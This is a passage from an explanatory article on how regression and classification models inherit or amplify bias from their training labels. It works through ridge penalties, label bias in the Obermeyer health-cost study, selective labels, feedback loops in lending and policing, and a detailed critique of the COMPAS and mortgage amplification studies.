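The most common penalty on large weights, the L2 or ridge penalty, is proportional to the square of each weight. Two small weights therefore add a smaller penalty than one large weight with the same effect. If the model has both a group indicator and proxies for it, the penalty shifts some of the weight from the indicator to the proxies.

The table shows how large this shift is in a linear regression for the bank whose staff judged by group alone. The ridge penalty is strong enough to halve a feature's weight when it is the only feature in the model. The last column shows the results with the remedy of averaging out the group.

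| Model | Weight on group | Weight on each proxy | Average gap | Gap with group averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.240 | 0 | 24 points | 0 points |
| Ridge penalty, one proxy | 0.108 | 0.040 | 13.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Ridge penalty, nine proxies | 0.060 | 0.022 | 18.0 points | 11.9 points |

The penalty narrows the overall gap, but it also makes averaging out the group less effective. That remedy works only if the weight on group captures all of its direct effect, and with nine proxies about half of the original gap remains. An L1 penalty avoids this problem here because group predicts the staff's decisions better than any proxy does, so the penalty shrinks the weight on group and leaves the proxies' weights at exactly zero.

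Penalising only the group indicator makes the shift worse. As the indicator's weight falls from 0.24 to zero, the weight on district rises from zero to 0.144, the same weight it gets when the bank deletes the group column.

Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, prevent this by first using ordinary linear regression to remove the part of each feature that group membership predicts. They then penalise only the weight on group. What remains of district is uncorrelated with group, so the weight removed from group cannot shift to district, however strong the penalty. The analyst sets the maximum share of the variation in predictions that group can account for, which can be zero.

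The first step must not itself use a penalty. Scutari and colleagues point out that Komiyama and colleagues (2018) used ridge regression for this step in their experiments, which left some information about group membership in the features. In a simulated example, this distorted the measured share of variation due to the sensitive attributes by 3% to 5% under strict limits and by up to 16% under a looser one.

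At its strictest setting, Scutari and colleagues' method also removes differences that come from the features themselves. For the bank that judged everyone by district, it gives the same scores as Tierny and colleagues' correction. It also raises the same legal difficulty, because the bank has to use each applicant's group.

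## What if the labels record past discrimination?

A model that matches unfair labels perfectly shows no amplification but is still unjust. Suppose that 70% of the two-district bank's applicants in both North and South would have repaid a loan, but the old staff were prejudiced against South. The gap of 24 percentage points in the approval records is then entirely an error, because the two groups are equally creditworthy.

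This kind of label bias is common because developers can rarely measure what they want to predict. Instead, they use arrests as a proxy for crimes, loan approvals for creditworthiness, and hospital bills for illness.

### When spending stands in for illness

The clearest measured case comes from health care. Many American hospitals use commercial software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and label of one widely used product and compared the scores with the later health of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

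The product used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The product was nearly fair when judged by its own label, cost. Black patients with a median score later had costs of $5,147, and white patients had costs of $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and blood sugar than white patients with the same score. Those readings matter because a count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor.

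Hospitals and insurers spent about $1,801 less a year on black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a doctor or take time off work, even for people with insurance, and that distrust and discrimination also reduce care. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore rank a black patient below an equally sick white patient, whether or not the model is linear.

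To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not known in advance. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different labels.

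| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from costs to illness nearly doubled the share of black patients in the highest-risk group. The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the features and training process unchanged.

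Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking the people with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised their share to 26.9%.

### How much of the distortion reaches the scores

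A university or a bank may have no better label to switch to. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, worked out how much of the labels' bias a model then inherits. They borrowed their measure from studies that send employers identical CVs under different names. Take one application, produce a male and a female version by changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and compare the model's scores for the two. If the model predicts the biased label as well as its features allow, then

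bias with biased labels = bias with true labels + (d_m − d_f) × (π_m − π_f)

The first term on the right is the difference that the model would show even with fair labels. It need not be zero, because gender cues can stand in for a relevant feature that the developer left out. The terms d_m and d_f are the average amounts by which the biased labels overstate what men and women deserve, so d_m − d_f is the size of the distortion. The last factor measures how well the features reveal gender. Given the features alone, π_m is the average probability that the male version of an application belongs to a man, and π_f is the average probability that the female version belongs to a man. The factor is 1 if the features fully reveal gender and 0 if swapping the cues makes no difference.

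The formula applies to any model, linear or flexible, as long as the distortion depends only on group. Raters may mark some women down more than others, but the amount can't depend on the women's features.

The same algebra gives the gap between two groups' average scores, so it also applies to the bank whose staff judged by group alone. If A and B were equally creditworthy there, the first term is zero and the distortion is 24 points. The probability of belonging to A, estimated from district, averages 68% for members of A and 32% for members of B, a difference of 0.36. The model therefore reproduces 24 × 0.36, or 8.6 points, of the distortion, as the omitted-variable formula also gave.

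The assumption fails at the bank that was prejudiced against South. The labels there understate A's creditworthiness by 8 points on average and B's by 32, again a difference of 24 points. But the staff discriminated by district, which is the feature the model uses, so the model's average scores reproduce all 24 points instead of 8.6.

When the assumption holds, average scores reflect at most the full distortion, because the last factor cannot exceed 1. A wider gap must come from the first term or from a cut-off.

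Isley and colleagues tested the formula on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as correct. They added an average of b points to men's scores and subtracted an average of b points from women's, with b between 0 and 2.5. They converted the application texts into about 1,000 numerical features (embeddings) and fitted a ridge regression without gender as an input.

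Swapping the gender cues changed the estimated probability that an applicant was male by 91 percentage points, so the model's scores reproduced 91% of the distortion. With the officers' original scores as labels, the model favoured the female version by 0.67 points. For b = 1, the formula therefore gives a bias towards men of 2 × 0.912 − 0.67, or about 1.15 points. The measured biases matched the formula almost exactly. If the university admitted the top 20%, the share of women fell as b grew and was almost zero at b = 2.5. The result at b = 2.5 isn't evidence of amplification, because selecting directly by the altered scores would also have admitted very few women. Those scores put men five points further ahead on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17.

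Removing names, pronouns and other explicit cues only partly hid applicants' gender. Given one random application from a man and one from a woman, a model could still pick out the man's 81% of the time, compared with 99.6% with the cues left in. Averaging out gender penalised women because it also removed the 0.67 points in their favour, which seem to have reflected strengths that the embeddings captured poorly.

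The best results came from replacing the embeddings with 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. A language model scored every application on these measures. The model trained on these scores had almost no bias at any value of b, and it admitted the most women and the best-qualified class of all the methods tested. It was less accurate than the embedding-based model at predicting the biased labels but more accurate at predicting the original scores, so a developer who could test only against the biased labels would have chosen the embedding-based model.

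This remedy protects against different treatment of otherwise identical applications, but it can't guarantee fair weights. If women do more public service and raters mark women down, the model may learn to give public service too little weight, even though the measure is legitimate.

### When biased selection has the opposite effect

Besides changing the labels themselves, prejudice can affect who has a label at all. A bank predicting repayment has outcomes only for people it lent to, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom*, proved that in this situation prejudice against a group can make a model more favourable to that group.

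Suppose loan officers learn in an interview whether an applicant has savings but do not record it. Half of the applicants in each of two groups, A and B, have savings. 90% of applicants with savings would repay, as would 50% of those without, so the true repayment rate is 70% in both groups. The officers lend to everyone in group A, but only to people with savings in group B. The table shows what a model whose only input is group would predict for each choice of label.

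| Label | Records used | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | Approved applicants only | 70% | 90% |
| Approved | All applicants | 100% | 50% |
| Approved and repaid | All applicants | 70% | 45% |

In the first row, the members of B whom the prejudiced officers approved were unusually safe borrowers, so the model overrates everyone else in B. With a cut-off of 80%, it would lend to all of B and none of A. In the second row, the model reproduces the officers' prejudice. It does the same in the third row, where the analyst has filled in the missing outcomes by assuming that every refused applicant failed to repay.

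Rambachan and Roth call the first result bias reversal. In their model, officers approve members of A whose chance of repaying is at least c, and members of B whose chance is at least c + τ, where τ measures the prejudice against B. As τ rises, B's predicted repayment rate among approved borrowers rises or stays the same, while A's does not change. With either of the other two labels, more prejudice lowers B's predictions or leaves them unchanged.

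The reversal depends on several conditions:

- The analyst trains the model only on people whose outcome is known.
- The officers set a higher bar for B, but otherwise judge applicants sensibly.
- They use information that the records lack.
- The outcomes are accurate.

If the officers had instead refused half of B at random, B's borrowers would have repaid at the true rate of 70%, and the model would have scored both groups equally. If they had charged B higher interest and so caused more defaults, the records could have made B look riskier than it is.

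A reversal doesn't make the model fair or accurate either. The model overstates B's repayment rate by 20 points, and lending to people who cannot repay harms them as well as the bank. The theorem only compares models trained on records from more and less prejudiced officers, so it doesn't guarantee that a model will favor B over A.

If the model leaves out group membership, either group could benefit. Suppose the model in the example uses only district, with 80% of A in North and 80% of B in South. It predicts repayment rates of 72% for North and 83% for South, so B still benefits. But if the officers had set the higher bar only for B's applicants from North, North's borrowers would repay at 72% and South's at 70%. Most of the benefit from excluding B's weaker applicants would then go to A, because most people in North belong to A.

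Rambachan and Roth illustrated their theory with New York police records of more than 350,000 pedestrian searches from 2008 to 2013. They used logistic regression to estimate each person's chance of carrying contraband, with the officer's stated reason for the stop as one of the inputs. They then simulated officers who would search black people at a lower estimated chance than other people, and fitted new logistic regressions without the stated reasons. As the simulated prejudice grew, fewer black people fell in the top half of predicted risk when the label was contraband found in a search. More black people fell in the top half when the label was whether a person was searched, or when the analyst counted people who were not searched as carrying nothing. The simulated officers followed the theory's assumptions by design, so the simulation shows that the effect appears with realistic features,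 but not that real officers behave this way.

The original two-district model predicts approvals, so it inherits the prejudice in those decisions. Training it to predict repayment instead could reverse that prejudice, but only if the staff had judged unrecorded facts well.

### When a model's decisions become its next labels

A bank that keeps using its model will eventually refit it on newer records. Suppose 2,000 new people apply each year, with the same mix of groups and districts as before. The model approves everyone from North and nobody from South, and the bank adds these decisions to its records as labels.

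| Records used for fitting | Predicted approval, North and South | Average gap between A and B | Approved at a cut-off of 0.5, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old staff's decisions | 70% and 30% | 24 points | 80% and 20% |
| Plus one year of the model's decisions | 85% and 15% | 42 points | 80% and 20% |
| Plus two years | 90% and 10% | 48 points | 80% and 20% |
| The model's decisions alone | 100% and 0% | 60 points | 80% and 20% |

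The gap in decisions widens once, when the model replaces the staff, and then stays the same. The gap in average scores keeps growing towards 60 points, although nobody has learned anything new about the applicants. Accuracy also appears to improve, because more and more of the labels are the model's own output. In the last row, district predicts every label, so its weight would grow without limit if fitting continued.

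Using repayment as the label avoids this circle, but once the bank stops lending in South, it gets no new repayment records from there. If it uses only recent records, everyone in the data comes from North, and the bank cannot estimate a weight for district. If it keeps the old records, its view of South never changes, even if wages there rise. A bank that is too optimistic about a district will discover its mistake through defaults, but one that is too pessimistic to lend there gets no evidence against its view.

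The bank could learn more by lending to a random sample of the applicants its model rejects. Approving 5% of South's 1,000 applicants this way would give 50 outcomes, enough to estimate a 70% repayment rate to within about 13 percentage points. Because the bank would choose them at random, hidden selection by loan officers would not distort the estimate. The bank would have to accept some extra defaults and let chance decide among people with equal scores.

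In policing, feedback can widen an existing gap. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who chooses between two areas each day by drawing a coloured ball from an urn. The officer visits the area that matches the ball's colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn, which makes future visits to that area more likely.

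When both areas have the same crime rate, the officer's long-run split between them is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so the system never detects that the rates are equal. When the rates differ even slightly, say 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually spends all the time in the second. The feedback alone causes this, since visits are always proportional to the current estimates and there is no cut-off.

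Police records also include crimes that residents report, whether or not an officer was there. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports weaken the effect but don't remove it. They used estimated drug-use rates for the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents. By those rates, the busier area should get 56.7% of police time. When their simulation counted only crimes that police discovered, it sent all the police to that area. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, their formula gives the area about 60%. This assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate in both areas.

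Their remedy is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If the police go to one area 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, the analyst keeps 10% of the crimes discovered in the first area and 90% of those discovered in the second. This offsets the difference in attention. In year-long simulations of PredPol, a commercial system that predicts where crimes will occur, the original predictions swung widely between runs and did not settle on the correct split. With the correction, they varied around the correct split.

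The correction works only if officers sometimes visit both areas and each visit uncovers crime in proportion to how much there is. Reweighting can't make up for the bank's missing records from South, because the cut-off leaves nothing to reweight.

The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) also describes hiring tools trained on past data, including Amazon's, as creating runaway feedback loops. By contrast, retraining on the two-district bank's decisions preserves the gap in approvals without widening it further. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped its tool, which marked down CVs containing words like "women's". People usually blame biased hiring records, but Isley and colleagues point out that missing job-relevant features could have had the same effect even with fair labels.

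### Behaviour or enforcement?

Records alone can't show whether a recorded difference between groups is a distortion. Suppose police arrest 4% of one group and 2% of another in a year. At least two situations would produce the same arrest records. Perhaps 10% of each group committed a crime, and police caught 40% of the offenders in the first group but 20% in the second. Or perhaps police caught 20% of the offenders in both groups, and 20% of the first group offended compared with 10% of the second.

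Mayson argues that much of the debate about risk scores goes wrong because people assume one explanation or the other without saying so. Arrests are an incomplete record of crime. Nationally in 2017, police cleared only 46% of violent offences and 18% of property offences by arrest. That year, the arrest rate for black Americans was at least twice the rate for white Americans in every category except drunk driving, drunkenness and breaches of liquor laws. For murder and robbery, it was about seven times as high.

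Experts disagree about what such figures mean. Rashida Richardson and colleagues, whom Mayson cites, argue that police data document a department's own practices and biases and should never be treated as a record of crime. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who studied race, risk scores and later arrests in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, consider arrest for a violent offence a valid measure and attribute the racial difference in those arrests to differences in offending. Mayson takes no side on violent crime. The evidence of distortion is stronger for drugs because surveys measure drug use independently of the police.

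The usual tests for bias cannot show whether the labels record past discrimination. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, observe that most research on bias in these assessments in effect treats arrest as an unbiased measure of offending. A score like COMPAS can then pass a test of equal reliability across races even if arrests are a biased measure, much as the hospital software passed when it was tested against costs.

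Mayson argues that the two explanations call for different responses. If the labels are distorted, developers should find a better label or, if none exists, not predict the event at all. If the labels are sound and the groups really differ, no change to the model can remove the disparity without causing some other problem. She cites an experiment by the criminologist Richard Berk, who adjusted a juvenile risk model to forecast violent rearrests equally often for black and white youths. The adjusted model missed 92% of such rearrests among white youths and 98% among black youths. Since most violent crime occurs within racial groups, Mayson expects the missed crimes to fall disproportionately on black victims.

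Others would correct the data rather than abandon prediction. Undark's *To Reform Criminal Justice, Design a Racist Algorithm?* sets out the case for adjusting the records or the model to offset skewed policing, because uncorrected scores may deepen the disadvantage and start a vicious cycle. Mayson objects that an analyst who adjusts the figures without knowing the true offending rates replaces one unsupported picture with another. This objection is weaker if researchers can estimate those rates, though any correction would be only as accurate as the estimates. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) developed a method that estimates how many offences go unobserved, to measure how unequal arrest rates affect risk scores.

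Where groups do differ in risk, Mayson would have the authorities support people with high scores instead of restraining them. A high score would then do less harm, and an inflated one might bring extra help. But the hospital programme already offered support to people with high scores, and black patients missed out because the label understated their need.

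## What did studies of criminal justice and mortgage data find?

Two studies of American records report that a logistic regression enlarged the racial disparity in its training data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used scores from COMPAS, the risk tool for criminal defendants, and Zou and Khern-am-nuai used mortgage applications in *AI and Housing Discrimination* (2023). The disparity grew on the ratio that both studies chose, but it changed little or shrank on other measures of similar decisions. The classification cut-off alone could have produced this pattern.

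### COMPAS and a model with two features

COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The formula is a trade secret. The news organisation ProPublica published a large file of scores from Broward County, Florida, with records of later arrests, and researchers have used it heavily since. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues object that many papers treat such data as a benchmark without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice.

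Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did. So did a linear model with two features, age and number of prior convictions (Dartmouth, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*, 2018). The model was a logistic regression, and it performed almost identically to COMPAS on bias as well as accuracy (Chicago Policy Review, *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*).

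Equivant, which makes COMPAS, disputed the comparison in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that most of the 137 features Dressel and Farid described assess a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got similar results: 64% accuracy for untrained participants who received feedback, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression with five features. On three other data sets, the algorithms beat the participants. That weakens the claim that untrained people can match algorithms, but a simple regression still did at least as well as COMPAS.

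### The claim that regression made the disparity worse

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai split the COMPAS scores into high and low risk, then trained a logistic regression to predict each case's category. They compared the disparate impact ratio in the labels with the ratio in the model's predictions.

| Group compared with everyone else | Ratio in the labels | Ratio in the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 0.48 | 0.38 |
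| Hispanic defendants | 0.59 | 0.52 |

The ratio here is everyone else's high-risk rate divided by the group's rate. Black defendants were therefore 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label and 2.66 times as likely to get a high-risk prediction.

To express the change as a percentage, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai measure how far each ratio is from 1. That distance grew from 0.5179 to 0.6245:

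(0.6245 − 0.5179) / 0.5179 = 20.58%

They go on to write that the model accounts for 20.58% of the disparity in the output and the data for 79.42%. But 20.58% is the growth relative to the disparity in the data. The model's share of the final disparity is

(0.6245 − 0.5179) / 0.6245 = 17.1%

which leaves 82.9% for the data.

Their explanation is that arrests are a racially biased measure of crime, so a model that predicts arrests as accurately as possible will treat traits that correlate with being black as signs of risk. They expect the same of any model that maximises accuracy on a biased outcome, not only COMPAS or logistic regression.

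This explains why a disparity exists, but not why it should grow. A model that matched the biased labels perfectly would have the same ratio as the labels, 0.48.

### What was the model predicting?

The regression in this experiment was trained to predict COMPAS's own scores, not rearrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call the file COMPAS's training data, and infer that COMPAS probably amplifies bias by at least as much as their model. But COMPAS dates from 1998, and most of the assessments in the file are from 2013 and 2014. Because the experiment starts from COMPAS's output, it can't show whether COMPAS amplified bias in the data used to build it.

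The article also defines high risk in two ways. The main text uses a score of 6 or more, which splits COMPAS's medium band, while the appendix uses 5 or more, which combines the medium and high bands. The choice changes the share of people labeled high risk, and so affects both ratios.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also don't list the regression's inputs. Their table of variables includes race, so the model may have used it. If it did, and was fit without a penalty, its average prediction for each racial group would match that group's average label in the training data, and any amplification of bias in that data would have to come from the cut-off. The table also includes a recommended supervision level from 1 to 4. If that recommendation is based on the score, using it as an input would give the model information about the label it was predicting. The model's 86% accuracy is weak evidence that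 this happened, since most of the other variables describe age, sex, marital status and the stage of the case.

A third of the file's 60,789 rows are scores for the risk of reoffending, a third for the risk of violence and a third for the risk of missing court, so the file seems to hold three scores for each of about 20,263 assessments. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that the growth in disparity is statistically significant at p < 0.001. A test that treats the three rows from one assessment as separate people would overstate the certainty.

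The Hispanic results may not be a separate finding. In a later test on 1,244 people, the article counts 621 as black and 731 as Hispanic, which adds up to more than the total. These counts would fit if the "Hispanic" group contained all 621 black defendants and 110 other people. If the main analysis used the same coding, the second row of the table above largely repeats the first.

### The estimated effect of race

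Before training the model, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used three methods to estimate how much race itself affects COMPAS scores. The first made the two groups comparable by giving more weight to people whose features were unusual for their group. The second matched black defendants with similar people from other groups. The third, a causal forest, averaged comparisons from many decision trees. The researchers conclude that black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people.

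They write that these comparisons control for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location, but their table of variables contains no prior offences, current charge or income. Prior convictions are one of the two features that were enough to match COMPAS, so leaving them out could greatly distort the estimates. The units are also uncertain, because the first two methods fit logistic regressions, whose weights are changes in log-odds, not percentages. The same methods put married people's scores 31% to 33% below those of similar unmarried people, a larger effect than that of race.

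*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) includes prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. It treats race, sex and age as features that should not affect the score directly, and allows for two possible roles for the criminal record. If police arrest black people more often for the same conduct, part of race's effect on the score comes through the record, and controlling for the record removes that part from the estimate. If the record differs for other reasons, leaving it out overstates the effect of race.

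Age raises a similar problem. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes testing whether a model predicts rearrest any better than simply checking whether someone is under 25. A model that failed this test would do little more than flag young defendants.

### Could the cut-off explain the result?

Suppose each defendant has one of three profiles, and a model correctly estimates the chance of a high-risk label for each profile. Within a profile, the chance is the same for every race, but racial groups have different mixes of profiles.

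| Chance of a high-risk label | Share of black defendants | Share of others |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 12% |
| 40% | 40% | 10% |
| 10% | 28% | 78% |

A cut-off of 0.5 marks only people with the first profile as high risk.

| | Labels | Decisions at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants called high risk | 44.4% | 32% |
| Others called high risk | 21.4% | 12% |
| Ratio of high-risk rates | 0.48 | 0.38 |
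| Difference in high-risk rates | 23 points | 20 points |
| Ratio of low-risk rates | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The ratio of high-risk rates falls from 0.48 to 0.38, as in the study, although every probability is correct. High risk is the less common label, so the cut-off makes it rarer in both groups, and by a larger proportion in the group where it was already rarer. The difference between the groups' rates shrinks, and the ratio of low-risk rates moves closer to 1. Because this example is invented, it shows that the cut-off could by itself explain the study's result, but not that it does.

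Other figures in the article suggest the same thing. In the test on 1,244 people, the baseline model classified 35.1% of black defendants and 13.2% of others as high risk, a ratio of 0.37. A second model in that test classified nearly everyone as low risk, and its predictions matched the labels for 52.5% of black defendants and 78.2% of others. If those labels were again the COMPAS scores, as the text implies, about 47% of black defendants and 22% of others must have been labeled high risk.

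The difference between the groups therefore fell from about 26 percentage points in the labels to 22 in the predictions. The few people whom the second model called high risk leave some uncertainty, but the difference in the labels was at least 22 points. The ratio of low-risk rates rose from about 0.67 to 0.75. This ratio matters because Cofone and Khern-am-nuai introduce their measure as a comparison of favourable outcomes, and a low-risk label is the favourable outcome for a defendant.

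The amplification also varied between baseline models. Another baseline, apparently tested on the same people, classified 48% of black defendants and 22% of others as high risk, almost the same rates as in the labels. The article calls both baselines "Model 0" and doesn't explain why they differ.

The follow-up data are better evidence of amplification by COMPAS itself. Within two years, police rearrested 42% of the black defendants in the test and 29% of the others, a difference of 13 points. COMPAS marked roughly 35% of people as high risk, about the same share as police rearrested, but the difference between the two groups was about 26 points. (ProPublica's original file counted some rearrests outside the two-year window, and without the correction the rates in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* are 55% and 41%.) Wang and Russakovsky found almost no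 amplification in COMPAS, so the size of the effect may depend on the measure, the records and the cutoff researchers use for the score.

The most useful further result for showing what the regression did would be each group's average predicted probability before the cut-off. If those averages still gave a ratio of 0.48, the cut-off would account for all the growth. Researchers could also choose a cut-off that marks as many people high risk as the labels do, analyse the three kinds of score separately, and run the model with and without race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai measured amplification only for logistic regression, though they write about "common AI models" in general. To learn whether the weighted sum matters, they would need to train a flexible model on the same inputs and apply the same cut-off.

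### A fair model that calls almost everyone low risk

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai next trained models under a fairness constraint, a condition that the predictions must satisfy. Their first constraint, demographic parity, requires equal selection rates across groups. They tried a range of models and compared the baseline with the one closest to parity, identifying errors by checking predictions against rearrest within two years.

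| | Baseline | Parity model |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants called high risk | 218 of 621 | 14 of 621 |
| Others called high risk | 82 of 623 | 9 of 623 |
| High-risk label but no rearrest | 90 | 3 |
| Low-risk label but rearrested | 231 | 421 |
| Correct about rearrest | 74.2% | 65.9% |

The parity model labeled 98% of people low risk, so it barely distinguished between them. Labeling everyone low risk would have been right 64.5% of the time.

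Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that, because arrests are a biased stand-in for crime, the constraint doesn't reduce safety if it corrects the predictions by about as much as arrests are biased. But the parity model also missed 171 of the 179 people outside the black group whom police rearrested, and excessive arrests of black people can't justify those misses. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a useful risk score can be made fair without reducing safety. It might appeal more to people who want courts to stop using such scores, an option the article raises.

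They described their results as equivalent when they used equalised odds, a constraint that requires equal error rates. That model was less extreme, classifying 25% of black defendants and 10% of others as high risk. But its error rates still differed when measured against rearrests. Among people whom police did not rearrest, it classified 7.5% of black defendants and 2.7% of others as high risk.

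### Mortgage applications

Zou and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression on lenders' decisions about 2.9 million mortgage applications from 2019. The model used 25 features besides race, including the share of minority residents in the neighbourhood, an obvious proxy for race. The seven numerical features did not include the applicant's income or credit score.

In the data, lenders approved 18.1% of black applicants and 39.6% of others, a ratio of 0.457. The model approved 11.1% and 33.7%, a ratio of 0.328. Zou and Khern-am-nuai describe this as an increase in bias of more than 13 percentage points, though the ratio fell by 12.9 points. Measured as the ratio's distance from 1, the disparity grew by 23.8%, compared with 20.58% for COMPAS. The difference in approval rates rose only slightly, from 21.5 points to 22.6.

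They then tested the model on 572,326 applications, with and without a demographic parity constraint.

| | Lenders | Logistic regression | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 17.9% | 10.7% | 28.4% |
| Others approved | 39.7% | 28.1% | 29.8% |
| Difference | 21.7 points | 17.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Ratio of refusal rates | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
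| Agreement with lenders | | 87.2% | 84.4% |

Even without the constraint, the model narrowed the difference in approval rates by more than 4 points, although the ratio between them got worse. As with COMPAS, the less common outcome, in this case approval, became rarer in both groups. The model predicted refusal for 68,642 applications that lenders had approved, and approval for only 4,551 that lenders had refused.

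Approval was the less common outcome in the study, at 38% of applications, only because the data were selected in an unusual way. Jo, Liu and colleagues (2020) report in *Data Point* that official figures for 2019 show 15.1 million applications and 9.3 million loans, and DS News put the overall denial rate at 8.9%. In data with so few denials, a cut-off of 0.5 would approve nearly everyone and might reduce the disparity, as it did for the more lenient bank.

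The comparison group also inflates the disparity, because it includes nearly 600,000 applicants whose race is unknown, and lenders approved 47% of them. The approval rate for white applicants was 36%, which gives a ratio of 0.50. (The study's own table lists 57% for white applicants because it divides approvals by refusals instead of by applications.)

The estimates of the effect of race are hard to interpret. The weighting and matching methods gave values between −0.45 and −0.47, which the study presents as percentages, while the causal forest gave −0.04. The weighting and matching values are probably changes in log-odds, because an effect of 45 percentage points would be twice the total difference in approval rates.

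The constraint nearly closed the approval gap, from 17.40 points to 1.46. Approvals of black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, well above the 7,895 that lenders had approved, and approvals of others rose by 6%. But the model's agreement with lenders' decisions fell by 15 points for black applicants and 2 points for others. The number of applications it approved that lenders had refused rose from 4,551 to 21,039. The average approved loan for black applicants fell from $258,250 to $163,820 because the model approved different applications.

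Zou and Khern-am-nuai conclude from these figures that the fair model left black applicants, white applicants and lenders all worse off. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai draw the opposite lesson from the same figures, arguing that lenders should not worry about lost accuracy if the outcome is racially skewed. They describe that outcome as similarity to people who repaid their loans, but the model learned only which applicants lenders had approved, and nobody knows how many of the 21,039 applicants would have repaid.

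## Do more flexible models do better?

The studies of COMPAS scores and mortgage applications trained only logistic regressions, so they can't show whether a flexible model would have produced smaller disparities from the same records. Other researchers have made that comparison, mostly with American loans. A flexible model can fit curves and interactions that a weighted sum misses, but this helps a group only if missing them caused the linear model's errors for that group.

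### Which errors flexibility can correct

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a model's average error in each group into three parts:

- Noise (N) is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the features don't fully determine the outcome.
- Bias (B) is the extra error of a model that is too simple to fit the true pattern. The word has its statistical meaning here and doesn't imply prejudice.
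- Variance (V) is the extra error that arises because the model learned from one limited sample of records.

The gap in error between groups 0 and 1 is then

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

A more flexible model reduces bias but usually increases variance. Collecting more records reduces variance, but reducing noise requires measuring new features. Chen and colleagues say that unequal bias is typical of linear models with the wrong form, which fit a curve well only over a small range.

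At the bank with credit histories, having a history predicted repayment in group A but not in group B. The table breaks down the average squared error at this bank for the pooled logistic regression and for a tree that can split on both group and history.

| | Pooled logistic regression, A and B | Tree with group and history, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.200 and 0.240 | 0.200 and 0.240 |
| Bias | 0.000 and 0.030 | 0 and 0 |
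| Variance | 0.000 and 0.000 | 0.000 and 0.005 |
| Total (before rounding the parts) | 0.201 and 0.271 | 0.200 and 0.245 |
| Gap | 0.070 | 0.044 |

The tree removes the bias in group B but adds a little variance, because it estimates one of B's repayment rates from only 20 people. Almost all of the remaining gap is noise, which no model can remove.

Chen and colleagues trained a random forest on American census records to predict, without using gender, who earned more than $50,000. It missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men, though the margin of error for women was wide. Logistic regression and decision trees gave similar results. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 reduced the gap between women and men by 40%. The researchers estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data.

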